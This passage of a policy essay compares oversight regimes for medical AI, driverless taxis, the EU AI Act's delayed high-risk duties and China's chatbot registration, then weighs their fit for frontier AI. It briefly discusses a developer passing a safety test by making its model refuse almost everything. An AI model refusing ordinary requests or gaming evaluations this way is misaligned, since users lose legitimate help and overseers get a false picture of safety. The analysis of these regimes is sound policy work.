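Few companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices authorised between 2023 and 2025 had one. Almarie and colleagues found plans in 16.7% of the 2024 summaries they examined. Inconsistent records may explain part of the difference. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found that the FDA's database and its summaries disagreed for 9 of 34 devices with plans. Nobody has clearly established why so few devices have plans.

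The plans also depend on someone noticing when a system gets worse. The public summaries in the radiology review didn't mention continuous monitoring or specify what drop in performance would trigger retraining. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after release, the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline because companies don't have to report it. There is no good evidence yet on whether advance approval has made patients safer or less safe.

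### Waymo and Cruise

No US regulator gives self-driving cars a driving test before they go on the road. In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars without a driver and then to offer them to the public. A second agency decides whether the companies can charge for rides. Both agencies rely heavily on what the companies tell them.

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo and General Motors' Cruise to run paid driverless taxis across San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it believed that Cruise withheld footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed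 this, but in 2024 it admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A driving test of Cruise's cars would probably not have included a pedestrian thrown into their path by another car. An auditor who examined Cruise's accident reporting might have had a better chance of spotting the problem there, which contributed at least as much as the crash to the loss of the company's permits. That supports auditing the company as well as its product.

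Waymo kept its permits and grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 by February 2026. It expanded city by city, and this staged release produced evidence that no test before release could have provided. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's researchers found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The researchers had a stake in the result, but crash reports are public, so outsiders can check much of it.

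Evidence on deaths takes much longer to collect. The research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. A regulator that demanded this evidence before release would have kept Waymo's cars off the road for years, and if Waymo's figures on injuries are right, more people would have been hurt.

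In November 2025 Waymo announced that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited parts of its safety programme, including how its staff help cars remotely. By then Waymo was giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week, so these audits can't explain its early growth. They may still help it persuade officials in new cities.

Cruise's failure also bears on the claim that one company's accident can set back a whole industry. Brundage and colleagues describe how contaminated baby formula from one Chinese producer in 2008 led to at least a decade of distrust of Chinese milk. Cruise's failure doesn't seem to have made Waymo's passengers distrust Waymo in the same way. They could see whose car they were getting into, and regulators had suspended only the company at fault. A hospital that buys scheduling software may not even know which frontier model it runs on, so distrust after an AI failure could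 spread more as it did with milk.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act originally gave companies until August 2, 2026 to meet its main rules for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used to sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Companies have to show that a system complies before they sell it. But the European standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline for writing the technical standards, and too few assessment bodies were ready.

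In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, which is 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months.

Unfinished standards worsen the shortage of outside assessors. Most companies can assess their own high-risk systems. A company that makes a facial recognition system can too if it follows the official standards, but until those standards are finished, it has to use an outside assessor.

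In 2023 the EU gave makers of older medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply with newer rules, largely because assessment bodies couldn't handle all the work in time.

The high-risk duties haven't begun, so nobody can measure their effect on harm. They have also had limited effect on the speed of releases so far, because companies can keep selling systems while the shortage of assessors delays the checks. The delay helps companies that weren't ready, but it's hard on those that spent money to comply by 2026 while competitors waited.

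The EU AI Act treats updates much as the FDA does. A company needs a new assessment if it substantially changes a high-risk system, unless it described the change in its first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description has to be. Until someone settles this, a company might pay for an unnecessary assessment out of caution or carelessly skip a required one.

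### China's registration of chatbots

Since August 15, 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the Chinese public. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only for its own research or internal work.

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on March 16, 2023, but didn't open it to everyone until August 31, when regulators cleared the first group of services. Most users waited 168 days. The rules weren't in force for most of that period, so uncertainty about them contributed at least as much to the wait as testing did.

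Approvals soon became routine. China's internet regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, or more than four a week. The total passed 600 in November 2025. Companies whose apps use an already registered model can follow a simpler process with local officials. These totals don't show how long each company waited or how many gave up, but the system hasn't stopped a large market from developing.

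A standard published in early 2024 made the requirements unusually precise. It lists 31 risks, including threats to the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and requires companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer.

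The last requirement would be worth copying elsewhere. Without it, a developer could pass by making its model refuse almost everything, and the model would look safer but be much less useful. A company can also run these tests itself before it applies, to find out whether it is likely to pass.

But a precise standard can still be a poor test of danger. Much of this one concerns political speech, and it mostly measures what a chatbot says rather than what it can do, such as breaking into a company's network. The 90% pass mark would be far too low for a rare but catastrophic fault. No public study seems to show whether registered services cause less harm than unregistered ones would.

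### How the systems compare

| Market | Capacity to review | Clarity of the standard | Treatment of updates | How well the check predicts harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Short until fees paid for more staff | High, after decades of practice | Many changes need approval | Fairly well, except for rare side effects |
| US medical AI | Median review of 162 days in 2024 | Moderate; most devices are compared with an older one | Companies can get planned changes approved in advance | Accuracy is measurable, but slow decline is easy to miss |
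| Driverless taxis in California | Officials rely on companies' reports | Low; no driving test | Companies update software but need approval for new areas | Poorly before release, much better after millions of miles |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Too few assessors | Low; standards were late | Exempt if the company described the change in advance | Unknown |
| Chatbots in China | Hundreds of registrations a year | High, with numerical pass marks | Simpler process for apps using registered models | Unknown for harm outside the conversation |

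The FDA's experience is the best evidence that paying for reviewers can shorten waits without obviously making products more dangerous. A regulator that can't get enough reviewers may let companies review their own products. Brundage and colleagues describe how the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. In an internal survey, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management.

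A clear standard also saves time, though it can test for the wrong thing. China could register hundreds of services because everyone knew the pass marks, while the EU had to postpone its obligations because nobody had finished writing the standards. American drug regulators had a clear standard that was also closely related to the harm they worried about, since trials measure what happens to patients who take the drug. None of the AI systems in the table has a pre-release test that is both clear and as closely related to harm as a drug trial is.

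Medical AI review shows how an easier standard can save time. In 2024 the FDA cleared about 95% of AI devices by comparing them with something already on the market. This took a median of 151 days, against 372 for devices with nothing comparable. Frontier developers take the same shortcut when they compare a new model with an older one they have already judged safe. In both cases, the comparison is reliable only if the original judgement was sound. Outsiders often can't check that judgement, because only 29% of the FDA's summaries gave both basic measures of accuracy, as Almarie and colleagues report.

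### Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

The biggest difference between drugs and frontier models is how fast they change. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, and patients may take it for decades. In the study that Pharma Manufacturing describes, half of the severe warnings appeared after a drug had been on sale for 12 years, and those warnings were still useful to doctors. A warning about a frontier model two years after its release would come too late, because most customers would have stopped using it. If each of OpenAI's autumn releases had gone through a 162-day review like the one for medical AI, the company would have finished about ten more releases by the time the first review ended.

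Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider drug approval, aircraft certification and nuclear licensing as precedents for requiring developers to get government permission before they release or even train an AI model. They support restricting dangerous models but warn that ordinary government procedures may be too slow for AI. Brundage and colleagues note that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each conclusion state the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when those conditions change.

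Frontier models also have far more uses. Fibresolve answers one question about one group of diseases, and researchers could test it on 300 patients whose diagnoses they already knew. A driverless taxi does many things, but officials can count its crashes per mile. A frontier model might help a nurse write notes and a bank check its software. No single trial or crash rate covers all of these uses, and customers keep finding new ones that the auditor never considered.

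This makes the FDA's approach to updates harder to copy than it looks, because a plan can't cover a new intended use. Auditors could borrow the approach for a product with a narrow purpose, such as a system that summarises hospital notes, and for specific dangers in the underlying model, such as help with biological weapons.

Finally, drug and car regulators can learn from limited harm. A drugmaker can withdraw a drug that injures a few patients, and California could suspend Cruise after one serious accident. Withdrawing a product after it causes harm works less well for an AI model whose weights anyone can download, or for one that could help someone kill thousands of people the first time it fails. It also can't prevent a model from causing damage before its release, as several did in the summer of 2026.
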